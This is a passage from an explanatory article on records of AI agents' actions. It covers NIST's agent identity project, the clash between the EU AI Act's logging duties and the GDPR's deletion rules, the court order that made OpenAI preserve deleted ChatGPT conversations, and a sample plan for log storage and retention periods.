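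Two of the proposed topics concern records. Under "logging and transparency", the project would link each action to the identity of the agent that took it, and make the data it generated and the outcome visible. Under "tracking data flows", it would record where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a company could consider their origin before allowing an action. The same record could help an operator find copies after revoking access, although Booth and colleagues propose it for a different purpose.

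In the paper, Booth and colleagues raise more questions than they answer. They ask how agents can log their actions and intentions so that others can verify the record and nobody can alter it, and how to connect an action to the person who authorized it. They also ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. This last question matters for logs because an agent may combine two harmless records into a sensitive answer, which a full-text log will save.

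The project excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so it does not cover delayed permission changes in search indexes, at least for simple assistants. It may still cover an agent that uses an index as one of several tools, since it includes agents that gather context from other resources as they work. The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that copied WorkOS's records.

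NIST still has not published the guide. It has received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On 27 October, it followed the August blog post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) NIST now accepts comments continuously, and the project's status is still "soliciting comments".

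Work on tokens has moved faster. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The concept paper had listed these guidelines as relevant to agents. They cover how US government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

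### European duties to keep and to delete

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits how long organizations may keep personal data. The GDPR calls the organization that decides why and how to use the data the controller, and a company that handles data on the controller's behalf a processor.

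| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Builders of high-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Builders of high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
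| GDPR, Article 5 | Controllers | Keep data that identifies people no longer than its purpose requires |
| GDPR, Article 17 | Controllers | Erase a person's data without undue delay when, for example, they withdraw consent or the data is no longer needed |
| GDPR, Article 28 | Processors, through their contracts | Follow the controller's instructions, and delete or return the data when the service ends |

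The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties would probably apply to an agent that decides whether customers get credit, but not to one that answers billing questions.

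Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law, including data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR allows an organization to refuse erasure when EU or national law obliges it to keep the data. If a customer asks a bank to erase an agent's two-month-old log of their loan application, each law could be read as deferring to the other.

The bank can avoid most of the conflict by leaving the text out of the log. Article 12 requires records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't require full prompts or results. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features are an exception, because their logs must include the input that led to a match. The bank could keep an entry like the sample above for six months and still erase the application itself. The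 entry would remain personal data as long as the bank could connect its identifiers to the customer, so the bank would need a reason for keeping it and a date for deleting it.

The GDPR also gives companies a reason to keep some logs. A company that discovers a breach must generally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice must say, where possible, how many people and records were affected. A company could hardly estimate those numbers in time without a log of what its agent read.

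### An order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyright in developing AI systems such as ChatGPT. In January 2025 the Times and other news organizations told the court that OpenAI was deleting logs of ChatGPT's output, which they wanted as evidence.

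The court at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. At a conference on 22 January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang asked whether OpenAI could separate the conversations that users had asked it to delete, or anonymize them. OpenAI objected to a blanket order, citing its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations".

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang noted that OpenAI had not yet said whether it would save and separate these logs without an order, and that the news organizations had suggested in their latest letter that the number of deleted conversations was significant.

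| Covered by the order | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models | API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement |

According to OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, OpenAI normally deletes a conversation within 30 days of a user's request, and deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Under a Zero Data Retention agreement, OpenAI never stores the prompts or answers, so it had none to preserve under the preservation order.

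Suppose the support agent had run on OpenAI's API without such an agreement, with customer records in its prompts, and the company had revoked the agent's access to its data stores on 1 June 2025. The company could have expected OpenAI to delete its logs of those records by about 1 July, but the order required OpenAI to keep them. The company could not have changed that through its own tokens, indexes or agent memory.

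### The arguments for and against the order

The news organizations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the conversation or use a temporary chat (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats*). If so, the conversations OpenAI kept would understate how often people did this.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. If users delete 10% of all conversations, and 5% of the deleted conversations reproduce news articles but only 1% of the others do, the overall share is

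$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$$

Someone who examined only the surviving conversations would find 1% and miss more than a quarter of the cases. Nobody knew the real numbers, and the news organizations could not easily get them while OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

The day after the order, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider it. OpenAI (2025) argued in its letter that the order would make it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses and governments. Wang denied the request on 16 May. At a hearing on 27 May, she tried to reassure users that their data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

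OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its 3 June objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the company called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and argued that no evidence justified it. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

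The news organizations had a good reason to want some deleted conversations, but a weaker case for making OpenAI keep them all. In the made-up example, a random sample of 100,000 deleted conversations would usually measure the 5% share to within 0.14 percentage points. OpenAI could have removed names from the sample and continued to delete the rest. A sample would be much less useful for finding a particular article. If only one deleted conversation in ten million reproduced the article, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including that conversation.

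The order was also hard to reconcile with European law. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so it does not cover a New York court order. OpenAI might have relied on a separate exception for data needed in legal claims, but it is debatable whether that would cover every conversation from people who had nothing to do with the case. Lightcap addressed whether the order violated the GDPR but did not settle the question, writing that OpenAI had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet the company's privacy standards.

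### What happened to the conversations

OpenAI's duty to keep new deletions ended on 26 September 2025, 136 days after the order. In an update on 22 October, Lightcap wrote that OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it would still store a limited set of other users' data dating from April to September 2025 because the Times still wanted it. The set presumably starts in April because conversations that users deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day period when Wang issued the order.

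A user outside Europe who deleted a conversation on 20 April could therefore have expected it to be gone by 20 May, but OpenAI may still have had it in October. OpenAI had not given the stored data to the Times or the court by then, and it has not announced that the data has since been deleted.

The two sides also fought over a different set of 20 million conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The Times had first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. OpenAI appealed Wang's order to provide the sample, then complied after the district judge ruled. It first processed the conversations to remove or mask personal information, then made them available under controls meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case.

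Removing names protects people imperfectly, because they often describe their health, work or family in enough detail to identify themselves. OpenAI also drew criticism for having so much data to hand over. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. He added that minimizing data includes not keeping it longer than necessary.

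### Separate storage, restricted access and fixed periods

OpenAI kept the data covered by the order in a separate, secure system. Only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. A company can apply the same precautions to its agents' logs before any court is involved. The periods in this plan for the support agent are illustrative.

| Record | Where the company keeps it | Who can read it | When the company deletes it |
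|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with identifiers and keyed hashes | A log store that no agent can change | The security team | After 12 months |
| Full prompts and results | A separate encrypted store | Two named investigators, whose own reads go into a log | After 30 days |
| The key for the hashes | A key service | The key service, on an investigator's request | With the last entries that use it |
| Anything a court orders the company to keep | A third store, closed to ordinary searches | The legal team and a few security staff | When the court allows it |

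Keeping full text for 30 days would have been enough for WorkOS, which noticed its intruder after five days, and for Cloudflare, which learned of the Drift breach 11 days after the first login. That would have been too short for Salesloft, whose intruder got in months before the known thefts of customer data. For an intrusion like that, investigators would have the identifiers but not the text.

The company would also have to fit erasure requests into the plan. If a customer asks for erasure on 1 March, the company can delete their account record at once, and the last full prompt that mentions them will expire by 31 March. After that, the identifiers in the remaining entries no longer lead to a name, unless someone has kept a backup or another table that links the two. This protects the customer, but if the company discovers in June that an attacker controlled the agent in February, it may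 not be able to warn that customer.

Storing the data separately limits who sees it, but an intruder could still steal it, an employee with access could misuse it, and a court could order the company to disclose it. To someone who asked for deletion, the company hasn't done what they asked. A court can also suspend a fixed retention period, as happened with OpenAI's 30-day limit.

A company can prepare for such an order by labelling each log entry with a date, customer, region and purpose. It can then offer to preserve only the entries relevant to the dispute. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) presents the OpenAI rulings as an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate, privacy-conscious ways of providing evidence. One of Wang's stated reasons for the order was that OpenAI had not explained, in January or in its later filings,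 whether it could separate the deleted conversations.

The order affected all API customers except those who had arranged for OpenAI to store nothing. The support agent's company could make the same arrangement with its model provider and keep the only log itself. It would then control who can access the log and when it is deleted, though a court could still order the company to preserve it. The company would also have to set up the log before the agent's first read, because the provider would have no copy.
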